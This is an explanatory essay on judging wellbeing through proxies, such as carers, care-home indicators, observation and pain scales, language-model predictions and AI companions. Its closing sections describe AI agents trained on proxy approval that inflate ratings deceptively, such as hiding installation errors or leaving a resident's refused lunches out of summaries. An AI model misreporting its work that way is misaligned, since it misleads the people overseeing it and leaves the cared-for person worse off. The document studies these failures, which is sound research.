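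A service can also help carers without measurably improving the person's quality of life. Orrell, Yates and colleagues (2017) tested a version of cognitive stimulation that family carers deliver at home, with 356 pairs of carers and people with dementia. The sessions did not significantly change the thinking or self-rated quality of life of the people with dementia, but the carers had better health-related quality of life than those in the comparison group. This benefit is a good reason to offer the sessions to carers who want them, but it would also be a reason to distrust any improvement in how those carers rated their relatives.

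### The lecanemab appraisal

NICE rejected lecanemab in 2024 and again in its final draft guidance of June 2025, and the manufacturer appealed. Lower utilities can make a treatment look better or worse, depending on what it does, as with the disabled man and his wife. Kinchin, however, assumes that the low utilities from proxies count against lecanemab.

In the German study of 174 pairs, the average utility was 0.75 based on ratings by people with dementia and 0.68 based on ratings by their carers. A treatment that gave someone an extra year of life in that state would be worth 0.75 QALYs by the first figure and 0.68 by the second. If the extra year cost £15,000, each QALY would cost £20,000 using self-ratings and about £22,100 using proxy ratings. In this example, proxy ratings make the treatment look worse by raising its cost per QALY by about a tenth.

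Now suppose a treatment improves people's health without extending their lives, and proxies always give utilities 0.07 too low. If the self-rated utility rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the proxy-rated one rises from 0.68 to 0.73. Both show a gain of 0.05 QALYs per person per year, because the constant bias cancels out.

Lecanemab is meant to delay decline, so its value depends heavily on how much worse the next stage is. NICE estimated that lecanemab and a similar drug delay the move from mild to moderate Alzheimer's by four to six months. Suppose the delay is six months, and average utility falls from the mild to the moderate stage from 0.75 to 0.73 by self-ratings but from 0.68 to 0.55 by proxy ratings. The lower figure in each pair is invented, but proxy ratings do tend to fall faster than self-ratings as dementia advances. The delay would then be worth 0.01 QALYs by self-ratings and 0.065 by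 proxy ratings, more than six times as much.

Switching to self-ratings could therefore weaken the case for lecanemab. Any extra years of life would count for more but the delay in decline would count for less, so the net effect depends on how much of each the drug provides. People who think self-ratings miss part of the harm of dementia will see this as a reason to use proxy ratings, while those who think people adapt well will conclude that delaying moderate dementia is worth less than relatives suppose.

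### Australia's care-home indicator

Australia uses self-ratings and proxy ratings together to judge care homes. Since April 2023, every government-subsidised home has had to report every three months how many of its residents have a "good" or "excellent" quality of life. Homes measure this with the QOL-ACC, which is scored from 0 to 24. A score of 19 to 21 counts as good, and 22 or more as excellent.

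The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Aged Care Quality Indicator Program (QI Program) Quick Reference Guide* sets out three ways of answering. Residents with no or mild cognitive impairment fill in the form themselves. An interviewer helps those who have trouble reading the questions or writing the answers. A proxy answers for residents who can't answer even with an interviewer's help, such as those with severe dementia. According to AIHW, the government's health statistics agency, the interviewer may be a member of staff, and the proxy may be a relative or a paid carer. Staff may therefore supply some of the ratings that the public uses to judge the home where they work.

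The table gives the percentage of residents with a good or excellent quality of life, by type of respondent, from AIHW's *Residential Aged Care Quality Indicators* (2024, 2025).

| Who answered | April–June 2023 | April–June 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident alone | 74.4 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| Resident with an interviewer | 72.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Proxy | 55.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| All | 69.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 |

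In early 2025, the results covered 136,947 residents, and proxies answered for 22,997 of them (17%). The proxy figure was 16.6 points below the figure for residents who answered alone. The two figures come from different people, and residents who need a proxy are usually more ill, so the gap doesn't measure proxy bias.

The homes' other survey, about the quality of care, uses the same three ways of answering. In it, 81.7% of proxies' ratings were good or excellent, compared with 83.8% from residents who answered alone, so proxies don't seem to give much lower ratings to everything. The gap in quality-of-life ratings may exist because the residents they answer for have worse lives despite good care, or because proxies underestimate residents' quality of life in particular. Paid carers may also be generous when they rate care that they or their colleagues provide.

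The cut-off at 19 points can turn a small bias into a large difference in percentages. If a resident would score 19 but her daughter chooses a slightly lower answer to one question, the resident scores 18, moves from "good" to "moderate" and no longer counts towards the home's percentage. The size of the effect depends on how many residents are close to the cut-off.

All three groups improved by 4.7 to 7.4 points between 2023 and 2025, so a change in the mix of respondents can explain little of the overall rise. But the rise doesn't show that care got better. Homes collect the answers themselves, and a resident may not want to tell staff that she is unhappy. AIHW's *Residential Aged Care Quality Indicators* (2026) reports that 31% of residents were left out between January and March 2026, mostly because they chose not to answer. At 196 homes, every resident counted was recorded as having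 a good or excellent quality of life. This may be accurate for some homes, but nobody had independently checked the figures against the homes' records. The government has since set up a programme to check a sample each quarter.

### How the mix of respondents changes a home's score

*Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* warns that homes with more residents who can't answer for themselves may get lower scores for that reason alone. An invented example shows how. Three homes each have 50 residents:

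| Home | Good or excellent, residents' own answers | Good or excellent, proxies' answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgrove | 36 of 45 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| Birchwood | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 70% |
| Cedar Court | 21 of 25 (84%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 74% |

Birchwood scores the same as Ashgrove with each type of respondent, but eight points lower overall because it has more proxies. Cedar Court scores higher than Ashgrove with both types but lower overall. Eight points is a noticeable difference, since the middle half of Australian homes scored between 63% and 88% in early 2025.

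This problem exists whether or not the proxies are right, because in both cases Birchwood loses points for something other than a fault in its care. If its 25 proxies are too pessimistic, the home loses points for their bias, and if they are accurate, it loses points for taking in people with severe dementia.

The mix can also produce a false improvement. Suppose Birchwood trains its interviewers, and 15 residents who used to have proxies start answering for themselves. That is a good change, but if they answer like the other residents, 80% of them will report a good or excellent quality of life, and the home's score will rise from 70% to 76% without any improvement in how happy they are.

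Such a shift may be possible in many homes. In a pilot at two Melbourne homes, 94% of the residents whom staff interviewed could answer the EQ-5D-5L (Engel, Devlin and colleagues, 2025, *Feasibility of Routine Quality-of-Life Measurement in Residential Aged Care*). Residents who take part in a study are probably more able than those who don't, so the national figure would be lower. The staff who acted as proxies said they knew the resident very well in only 20% of cases. In 73%, they thought the resident would give a better rating than they had, although the form had asked them to answer as the resident would.

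Statisticians could correct for the mix of respondents by weighting every home's scores to match the national split, in which residents supply 83% of the answers and proxies 17%. With those weights, Ashgrove and Birchwood would both score 77% and Cedar Court 81%. However, the average home has only about nine proxies, so one proxy changing from "moderate" to "good" moves the proxy score by 11 points. The correction also treats all proxies alike, although one home might rely on daughters and another on its own nurses.

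Measuring change over time is also difficult. If a proxy always rates too high or too low by the same amount, that error cancels out only when the same person does each rating. In early 2025, 4.8% of personal care staff left their employer within three months. A home that relies on staff as proxies may therefore be comparing one care worker's rating in March with another's in December.

For now, the mix of respondents can't affect a home's official star rating, because quality of life isn't one of the five indicators that AIHW lists as counting towards the stars, which include falls and pressure injuries. A third of the rating comes from a separate yearly survey of residents by an independent organisation. The star system adjusts three of its five indicators for how much care residents need, but AIHW publishes the quality-of-life results without that adjustment.

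## Estimating wellbeing from behaviour and with AI

When someone can't answer questions about their own life, researchers can ask a relative. They have also tried having an observer score what the person does, using software to analyse the person's face, and asking a language model to guess how satisfied someone in that position would be. These estimates still need to be checked against something, often another person's judgement.

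### Observers in care homes

In Dementia Care Mapping, an observer sits in the shared rooms of a care home. Every five minutes, the observer records a code for what each resident is doing, from a list of 23, and a number for their mood and engagement. *A Pilot Study of the Impact of NHS Patient Transportation* explains that the number depends partly on the activity. For example, the code for people whom nobody responds to always comes with a low number.

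The numbers run from −5 to +5. In *Individual music therapy for managing neuropsychiatric symptoms for people with dementia*, a research assistant watched residents for two hours over lunch, which gives 24 five-minute periods. The researchers combined the numbers into one wellbeing score on the same scale. Suppose a man gets +3 for each of 16 periods spent eating and chatting, and −3 for each of eight spent calling for help that nobody gives. If the score is a simple average, he gets +1, which counts as wellbeing even though he went without help for 40 minutes.

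Different observers may give the same resident different scores. Thornton, Hatton and Tatham (2004) tested an earlier version of the method in *Dementia Care Mapping reconsidered*. When they compared observers' records of 20 people, agreement between observers (kappa) was below 0.6 for 11 of the 25 behaviour codes and for all six wellbeing values. The records also made people look more active than they were. This may be partly because the rules at the time told observers to code the best thing that happened in each period, not the main one. For example, if someone slumped in a chair for four minutes and then smiled at a passing nurse, the observer could code the smile.

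Thornton and colleagues also found a strong link between wellbeing scores and how much help people needed. People who need more help may really be worse off, but the method may also give them low scores because they can't join in activities. Sloane, Brooker and colleagues (2006) list several of these faults in *Dementia Care Mapping as a research instrument*, but think the method may come closer to the person's own perspective than other measures do.

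Madsø, Flo-Groeneboom and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 observation methods, including Dementia Care Mapping, in *Assessing Momentary Well-Being in People Living With Dementia*, and could not recommend any of them on the existing evidence. Only eight met their standard for agreement between observers, and they found no agreement figures for the current version of Dementia Care Mapping. None of the studies properly tested responsiveness, which is whether a method detects changes in wellbeing when they occur. Many of the methods had detected changes after an activity or treatment, but if a score doesn't change after a music session, nobody can tell whether the music had no effect or the method missed it.

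One of the methods, AwareCare, is for people with dementia as severe as Ruth's. The observer records which of 14 responses, such as making eye contact, smiling, frowning or reaching out, the person makes to things happening around them. Everyone in the AwareCare research showed some sign of awareness. This is useful to know about someone who hardly speaks, but a person who is aware of their surroundings can still be miserable.

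### What staff remember from the week

QUALIDEM is a questionnaire that care staff fill in about a person's behaviour. It has 37 statements for people with mild to severe dementia, such as "is cheerful" and "cries", and 18 for people with very severe dementia. In the original version, staff choose one of four answers from "never" to "often". Positive statements score 0 for "never" and 3 for "often", and negative statements score the other way round, so a higher score is always better. The questionnaire gives up to nine separate results, including positive mood, restlessness and social relations, which its developers advise against adding together.

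QUALIDEM's statements are about behaviour, but it is still a proxy rating. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life* (Towers, Rand and colleagues, 2025) used it in English care homes and describes the answers as covering behaviour over the previous week, so the staff were relying on memory. Asking how often a resident cried probably leaves less room for a care worker's own feelings than asking whether the resident is happy, but the care worker still has to have noticed the crying.

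Staff can agree closely on these questions. In *Item distribution, internal consistency and inter-rater reliability of the German version* (Dichter, Schwab and colleagues, 2016), four caregivers rated each of 91 German nursing home residents without seeing each other's answers. The ICC was at least 0.79 for nearly every part of the questionnaire, far above the pooled 0.30 between people with dementia and their proxies. The exception was negative mood, where the ICC fell to 0.64 for residents with very severe dementia, who are also the least able to report distress themselves.

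The caregivers had a guide with a definition and examples for every statement. While preparing it, Dichter and colleagues found that some caregivers from migrant backgrounds had understood the German phrase for "makes restless movements" to mean calm movements. The guide probably helped reduce such mistakes, but it can't show whether four colleagues who look after the same woman, and talk about her at handover, are all wrong about her in the same way.

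### Scoring pain

Pain is a narrower target than wellbeing, and it often has visible signs. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs. This is a shortened version of the scoring grid from PrescQIPP's *Pain assessment in advanced dementia (PAINAD) scale*:

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasionally laboured | Noisy and laboured |
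| Voice | No negative sounds | Occasional moan or groan | Repeated calling out, crying |
| Face | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
| Body | Relaxed | Tense, pacing or fidgeting | Rigid, fists clenched, striking out |
| Comforting | Not needed | Voice or touch helps | Nothing helps |

The total runs from 0 to 10. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults*, a 2026 study, treats 2 or more as probable pain. A woman who looks frightened and fidgets reaches that score even if she is only scared of an unfamiliar ward. A man in pain who lies still with a blank face could score 0. Some guides divide the total into mild, moderate and severe pain, but GVSU, a university in Michigan, notes that research has not confirmed those bands.

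The original test of PAINAD involved only 19 patients, according to *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia*. There is much more evidence now, and *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* covers 12 studies. It reports agreement between observers of 0.79 to 0.94 and correlations with related measures of 0.48 to 0.88, but rates the overall evidence as limited and the evidence on responsiveness as inadequate. The gap on responsiveness is serious because nurses often use a pain score to decide whether a painkiller has worked.

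PAINAD is based partly on FLACC, a scale for babies and young children. FLACC covers face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, each again scored from 0 to 2. A baby who whimpers, squirms and settles when someone picks her up gets one point each for cry, activity and consolability, a total of 3. She might be in pain, but a hungry or tired baby can behave the same way, so a nurse also has to consider when she last ate and slept. A score of 0 is also a limited measure of wellbeing, since a baby who isn't in pain may still be bored or lonely.

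### Reading faces by computer

Software for detecting pain or emotion usually starts with the face. Human coders were already using the Facial Action Coding System to break facial expressions down into small movements, such as a lowered brow. In the review of pain measures, trained coders agreed closely with each other (0.94), but their scores correlated only 0.12 to 0.46 with other measures. Software could therefore reproduce these coders' scores almost perfectly and still measure pain poorly.

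PainChek is a phone app that analyses the face and combines the result with a checklist that the carer fills in. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025) compared it with PAINAD and the Abbey Pain Scale in patients with dementia. The Abbey scale scores six signs from 0 to 3, including changes in behaviour and in the body. An observer fills in both scales by watching the patient, so the comparison could show at best that the app agrees with a trained observer. That would still be useful to a carer without that training. But if the app found real pain that the observer had missed, this would count as the app's mistake.

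Dementia can also change how people's faces show emotion. Madsø and colleagues report that people with mild to moderate dementia showed fewer facial emotions if they were apathetic. They add that face-based methods work less well when people wear glasses, have facial hair or are turned more than 45 degrees away. Software trained on healthy adults facing a camera may classify an apathetic man in profile as calm even when he isn't.

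For children, some researchers want to combine many sources of data. *Beyond benchmarks* (Snead, 2026) reviewed 30 articles on children with learning and developmental disabilities and found that current measures often depend on proxies and miss changes in the most severely disabled children. Snead suggests a "digital twin", a computer model of one child that would be updated with new data. No study in the review had tried this for quality of life. Sensors could record how long a child slept or how much she moved, but someone would still have to judge how an extra hour of sleep relates to how she feels. Babies could not be asked whether that judgement was right.

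### Predicting satisfaction from a profile

A language model can estimate someone's wellbeing without observing them. Powdthavee (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, using World Values Survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories who had rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Powdthavee gave six models a profile of each person, including age, country, education, work, income, recent hardship, religion and sense of control over life, but left out their ratings of happiness and life satisfaction. The models then estimated the life satisfaction rating each person would most likely have given.

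All six models correctly rated richer people as more satisfied on average, but somewhat overstated the difference. Their ratings also varied much too little among people on similar incomes. The standard deviation within income groups averaged 2.17 in people's own answers, and the table shows the models' lower figures.

| Source | Average standard deviation within income groups | Narrower than people's own answers by |
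|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Some narrowing is unavoidable, because two people with identical profiles can feel very different. If the facts in a profile explained a fifth of the variance in satisfaction, the best possible predictions would have a standard deviation about 45% as large as that of people's own ratings (the square root of 0.2). That is 55% narrower, close to what five of the six models produced. Powdthavee found that ordinary statistical models also narrowed the spread, even though they were trained on the survey's satisfaction ratings. Gemini's wider spread doesn't prove that it was more accurate, since random variation in its answers would also widen the spread.

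This most harms people whose wellbeing is unusual for their circumstances. For example, a man might rate his life 3 in an income group that averages 7. Even if Claude Sonnet 5 ranked everyone in the group correctly, the narrow spread of its estimates would place him at about 5.3. In reality the ranking would be wrong too, because he might have a good job, a family and no recent hardship, just like a neighbour who rates his life 9. Human proxies who are unsure can also give ratings too close to the middle, but they can notice that the man has stopped going out.

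A prediction can also change when the person's experience hasn't. In a follow-up with 2,000 of the profiles, Powdthavee changed only the stated income, and Claude's predictions rose by an average of 0.15 points for each step up the ten-step income scale. If Ruth's savings fell without her knowing, a model given this information might lower its estimate of her wellbeing, although her days would be the same.

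The survey covered the general population, not children or people with dementia specifically, so we don't know how large the errors would be for Ruth or Danny. They could well be larger for Ruth. People without dementia probably wrote most of the text about it that models are trained on, and outsiders often expect life with a disability to be worse than disabled people say it is. A model given only Margo's diagnosis would be unlikely to predict that she was one of the happiest people her medical student had met.

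### Predicting what a patient would choose

Other researchers want AI to represent a patient's wishes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes a prototype called ACPAgent, which Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built and tried with 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. Each participant told the program what mattered to them, such as independence or avoiding pain, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios about their own future health, from a treatable infection to only weeks to live. For each, they decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, then saw what the program recommended and why.

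Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 decisions (87%). In nine of these, the program recommended the opposite of the participant's first choice, and the participant accepted its recommendation after reading its reasons. The program therefore matched participants' first choices in 56 decisions (75%).

That is hardly better than a rule that ignores the individual. Always choosing resuscitation in the first two scenarios, where patients have a better outlook, and never in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. This comparison is a little unfair to the program, because it is easy to pick a good rule after seeing the answers. Still, the workshops give little evidence that the program had learned what was distinctive about each person.

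The nine reversals are also hard to interpret. The program may have helped people think more clearly about what they wanted, or they may have given it up because the program's reasons were fluent. A patient who has lost the ability to decide could not change their mind in either way, and would get the opposite of what they would have chosen.

A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates which treatment a patient would have chosen, and Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised version. Such a program works only if the patient's values affect its answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested a simpler form of this by adding statements of a patient's values, such as preferring quality of life over length of life, to two medical cases. Four language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how aggressive their recommended treatment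 was.

The models' answers acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The choice of model could affect the rating more than the patient's wishes did. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.0. These figures are rough because they come from only two cases, and a small change can be correct if a patient has only one sensible treatment. But they show that a program's statement that it considered someone's values is poor evidence that those values affected the result.

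Even an excellent preference predictor only estimates what a person would choose, whereas a wellbeing questionnaire measures how they feel. The predictor might be right that Ruth, at 75, would have refused a feeding tube, but that would give no information about whether she was lonely last Tuesday. Researchers can also test predictions of choices by asking people who can still decide, as Sim and colleagues did. They have no such answer to compare with an estimate of Ruth's present feelings, and Danny has made no adult choices on which to base a prediction.

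### Checking one estimate against another

A new measure of wellbeing has to be checked against another measure, and for people who can't report their own wellbeing, the easiest one to use is a proxy's rating. *Dementia care mapping as a research tool for measuring quality of life* (2002) found a correlation of 0.73 between wellbeing scores from Dementia Care Mapping and ratings from someone who knew the resident, and presented this as evidence that the method was valid. But observers and proxies may both have taken a resident's need for help as a sign of a bad life.

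QUALIDEM has the same problem. Towers and colleagues found that its scores correlated 0.33 to 0.49 with those from the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, but staff completed both questionnaires, so a staff member's gloomy view of a resident could have lowered both scores.

Disagreement between observers and proxies is also hard to interpret. In the review by Madsø and colleagues, observers' scores on three methods, including AwareCare, did not correlate with ratings of quality of life by staff or relatives. The observers may have seen something that the proxies missed, or the methods may be poor. The observers and proxies could also both be right, because the observers scored a few minutes and the proxies described a longer period.

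Training AI on proxy ratings would make the errors in those ratings harder to see. Suppose engineers train software on video of thousands of residents, with a carer's rating of each one. Errors caused by a carer's good or bad mood that day would largely average out, but errors that most carers share would not. Say two residents both have a true wellbeing of 60, but one needs help with washing, and carers typically take off ten points for that. The software will learn to rate that resident 50 and the other 60. When engineers test it against ratings from other carers, it will look accurate, and software that correctly gave both residents 60 would look worse. Similarly, if carers' ratings change only half as much as wellbeing does, the software's ratings will too.

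It is better to check behavioural scales against self-reports from people who can still give them. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)*, a 2025 study that tested a new pain scale against PAINAD, reports that PAINAD agrees well with what people with dementia say about their pain. A scale that matches PAINAD is therefore linked, at least indirectly, to patients' own accounts. Researchers could compare more wellbeing scales with self-reports. In the English care homes, 613 residents had an answer to a single question about their overall quality of life, and 442 of them had given it themselves, mostly with help from staff.

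This approach assumes that the signs mean the same thing in people who can no longer answer as in people who can. A smile may go with a good rating in mild dementia, but apathy can stop people smiling even when they still feel pleasure. Researchers can partly test the assumption by changing something whose effect they already know. If a woman's PAINAD score falls from 6 to 1 an hour after she takes a painkiller, she was probably in pain. However, the drug could also have made her too drowsy to moan or grimace, even if she still hurt.

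## Checking an AI agent through proxies

A proxy can't judge an AI service without knowing what it does, and some proxies don't even know that the person uses one. In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the teenagers said they used AI chatbots, while only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

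Much of this gap seems to come from parents who didn't know whether their teenager used chatbots, rather than from parents who said no. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure. If enough of the unsure parents had teenagers who used chatbots, every parent who answered yes or no could have been right. But some parents were probably wrong in each direction, and their errors partly cancel out.

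About four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Only 18% would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one, which gives some teenagers a reason not to tell their parents. A mother who doesn't know that her son confides in a chatbot can't say whether it helps him, and if he seems more cheerful, she may credit something else, such as a new school.

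Danny's father and Helen know about the AI but see little of what it does. Danny's father is usually cooking while the toy talks, and Helen relies on the agent's own weekly summary.

### Who rates AI companions

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots for people with dementia or milder memory problems and for their carers. Only eight were randomised trials, and none of their results had a low risk of bias.

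The largest trial, of 274 carers, tested PDC30, an automated programme that teaches and supports carers. After a month, carers who used it were less depressed and felt less burdened than carers on a waiting list, with effect sizes of 0.37 and 0.34. The carers were the right people to ask, because the programme was for them. But if carers who feel better also rate their relatives' wellbeing higher, PDC30 would seem to help the relatives even if their wellbeing had not changed.

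The main positive result also came from carers in a trial of Kabochan, a humanoid companion robot, with 103 care home residents. Carers reported being less distressed by residents' symptoms after 16 weeks with the robot, but Chan and colleagues report no significant differences in other health outcomes.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested a robot baby seal among 85 people with dementia in six group homes. Homes used the seal either once or three times a week for a month. With three sessions a week, carers' burden fell by a statistically significant 3.3 points. The severity of residents' symptoms fell by 2.0 points, which was not significant.

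On this questionnaire, a carer gives each symptom up to three points for severity and up to five for the distress it causes the carer. Severity and distress scores fell by almost the same share of their maximums, so the results don't support the conclusion that the seal helped the carers but not the residents. The carers gave both ratings and knew how often the seal was brought out, so the trial can't show whether residents became calmer or carers became more patient.

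*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a trial in which eight people with early dementia used MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, for about a month and gave their own opinions of it. They liked its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversations, and stressed that it couldn't replace human contact. A carer answering for them might not have made those criticisms if they were glad of the free time.

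People can also enjoy a companion without being better off. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. They said they enjoyed talking to the robot, and four wanted to keep it, but standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Because the study had only five women and no comparison group, it can't show whether the robot slowed a decline or did nothing.

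Long conversations are even weaker evidence. When one team upgraded a companion for ten people in long-term care to GPT-3.5, the average session grew from under three minutes to nearly 54. Chan and colleagues warn that longer sessions show engagement rather than better health. They found no large enough trial comparing a companion based on a language model with usual care.

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled five trials, with 472 participants in total, that measured quality of life or something close to it. The effect was 0.15 standard deviations in favour of the robots, but the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.71. Some trials used scales that people usually answer themselves, and others used a scale for late-stage dementia that carers fill in, so even a more precise average would not show whether people's own ratings or their carers' ratings had improved.

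Researchers have mostly studied young children by watching them play. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project on generative AI toys and children up to age five. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, researchers observed children with a cuddly toy called Gabbo, ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the toys could support language development but sometimes misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions.

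UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) covers a smaller University of Washington study in which eight children were curious about AI toys at first and later frustrated. Watching a play session is a good way to catch a toy giving a cheerful answer to a sad child, but it can't show whether a child who has owned the toy for six months is happier than he would have been without it. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that research on how children actually interact with such toys is still limited.

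### Two agents

Suppose the company offers Ruth two versions of its agent, neither of which lies. Agent A notices from the care workers' notes that Ruth is frightened at dusk, and moves a visit so that someone sits with her then. Agent B does not change Ruth's care, but takes over the paperwork and sends Helen warm, well-written updates.

The table includes both in the rating equation. Helen's rating rises by 0.5 points for each point of improvement in Ruth's wellbeing (b), 0.3 for each point in Helen's own quality of life (c), and 0.5 for each point in her trust in the service (d).

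| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Ruth's wellbeing | +10 | 0 |
| Effect on Helen's rating (× 0.5) | +5 | 0 |
| Change in Helen's own quality of life | 0 | +12 |
| Effect on Helen's rating (× 0.3) | 0 | +3.6 |
| Change in Helen's trust | 0 | +8 |
| Effect on Helen's rating (× 0.5) | 0 | +4 |
| Total change in Helen's rating | +5 | +7.6 |

Helen prefers agent B, although only agent A has helped her mother, Ruth. Agent A would have to improve Ruth's wellbeing by more than 15 points to score higher than agent B. Agent B could lower Ruth's wellbeing by five points and still outscore agent A, 5.1 to 5.

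These figures favor agent A because they assume Helen notices all of the improvement, but she lives two hours away and is rarely there at dusk. If she notices only a fifth of the improvement, agent A's score drops from 5 to 1.

Proxies may be particularly likely to miss sadness and fear. Chua, Brown and colleagues (2016) analysed 868 self-reports and 909 carers' reports from a London memory service in *Quality-of-life assessment in dementia*. Patients' depression scores correlated −0.55 with their own quality-of-life ratings on DEMQOL, but only −0.22 with carers' ratings on DEMQOL-Proxy. The difference may partly arise because patients usually answer the depression questions too, so a gloomy mood that day would worsen both scores. But the difference also fits the evidence that proxies judge feelings less well than abilities.

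Danny's father could make the same mistake. One toy might end its story after 20 minutes and suggest that Danny show his father a drawing, while another might keep Danny quiet until dinner is ready. The second toy makes the father's evening easier, whether or not it is better for Danny.

### Training on a proxy's approval

So far, Helen has made one mistaken choice between two agents. A company that uses such ratings to choose among many versions will make a larger mistake. Suppose the versions' effects on beneficiaries have a standard deviation of 4 points, which moves relatives' ratings by 2. Relief and trust move the ratings by another 4, independently of how much each version helps. If both follow a bell curve, the top-rated version will on average look like this:

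| Versions tried | Rating above average | Part due to relief and trust | Beneficiary's gain above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In this example, choosing the top-rated version still helps beneficiaries, but less than half as much as choosing the version that is best for them. The part of the top-rated version's rating that is unrelated to beneficiaries grows from 2 points to 9.

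Training can do worse than this, because it can shift effort from the beneficiary to the proxy. Suppose £10 of extra care improves Ruth's wellbeing by one point and Helen's rating by 0.5, while £10 spent on better updates to Helen improves her rating by 0.8. An agent trained to raise Helen's rating will learn to spend the £10 on updates, and to keep doing so as long as updates raise her rating more than care does.

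Many AI companies use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when the person comparing them sees only part of what the AI did. She sees some signs of each course of events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. She then chooses according to how good she expects each to be:

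probability of choosing the first = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × expected advantage of the first))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the option she thinks is better. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it favours whatever looks best to her.

An AI's behaviour can get the best ratings from a human rater without actually being the best. Lang and colleagues prove that when this happens, and the same events always produce the same signs, the behaviour must have at least one of two faults compared with optimal behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the AI gets better ratings partly by making the rater overestimate the results more. In overjustification, the AI makes the rater underestimate the results less, but the results are worse.

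In one of their examples, an AI that installs software learns to hide error messages, because the evaluator sees a log without errors and assumes the installation worked. Ruth's agent would do something similar if it left her refused lunches out of the summary. It would be overjustifying if it made care workers spend half of each visit photographing Ruth for Helen, because this would tell Helen more about the visits but make them less useful.

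Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes would help, but it may not be enough to work out her values. Suppose the summary reads "a quiet evening" whether Ruth was calm or too frightened to speak. Helen thinks there is an 80% chance that Ruth was calm, and rates the evening at 60. She might value a calm evening at 70 and a frightened one at 20, since 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. She might also value them at 75 and 0, or both at 60. The company can't tell from her ratings of quiet evenings how much she would mind Ruth being frightened.

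Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty "ambiguity". They tested a correction for the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulations. Training with the correction found the best behaviour in three simulations, though in one of these it did so by luck. Standard training found it in none.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. It describes an experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong movement. It proposes modelling what evaluators believe about particular features of an AI's behaviour, and looks for models that work without being exactly right. For Helen, the features might be whether Ruth is eating, in pain or alone, but someone would still have to find out what Helen assumes about each.

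In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping assistant to show the effect of training on early impressions. They trained one version on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as learning whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. A language model played the customer during training. The researchers then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after those who bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

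| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one assistant left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Waiting for the outcome before asking for ratings works well for televisions, because anyone can check the resolution. Helen may never find out whether Ruth was frightened on Tuesday evening, so waiting a month to ask her would not help as much.

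### Disloyal or misdirected?

If Agent B's developers told it to raise Helen's ratings and its summaries are accurate, it is an honest agent with the wrong target. Another agent might be told to serve Ruth and have a record that she refused lunches, but leave this out of its summaries because Helen gives better ratings without it. That agent is disloyal to Ruth, but Helen might give it the same score as Agent B.

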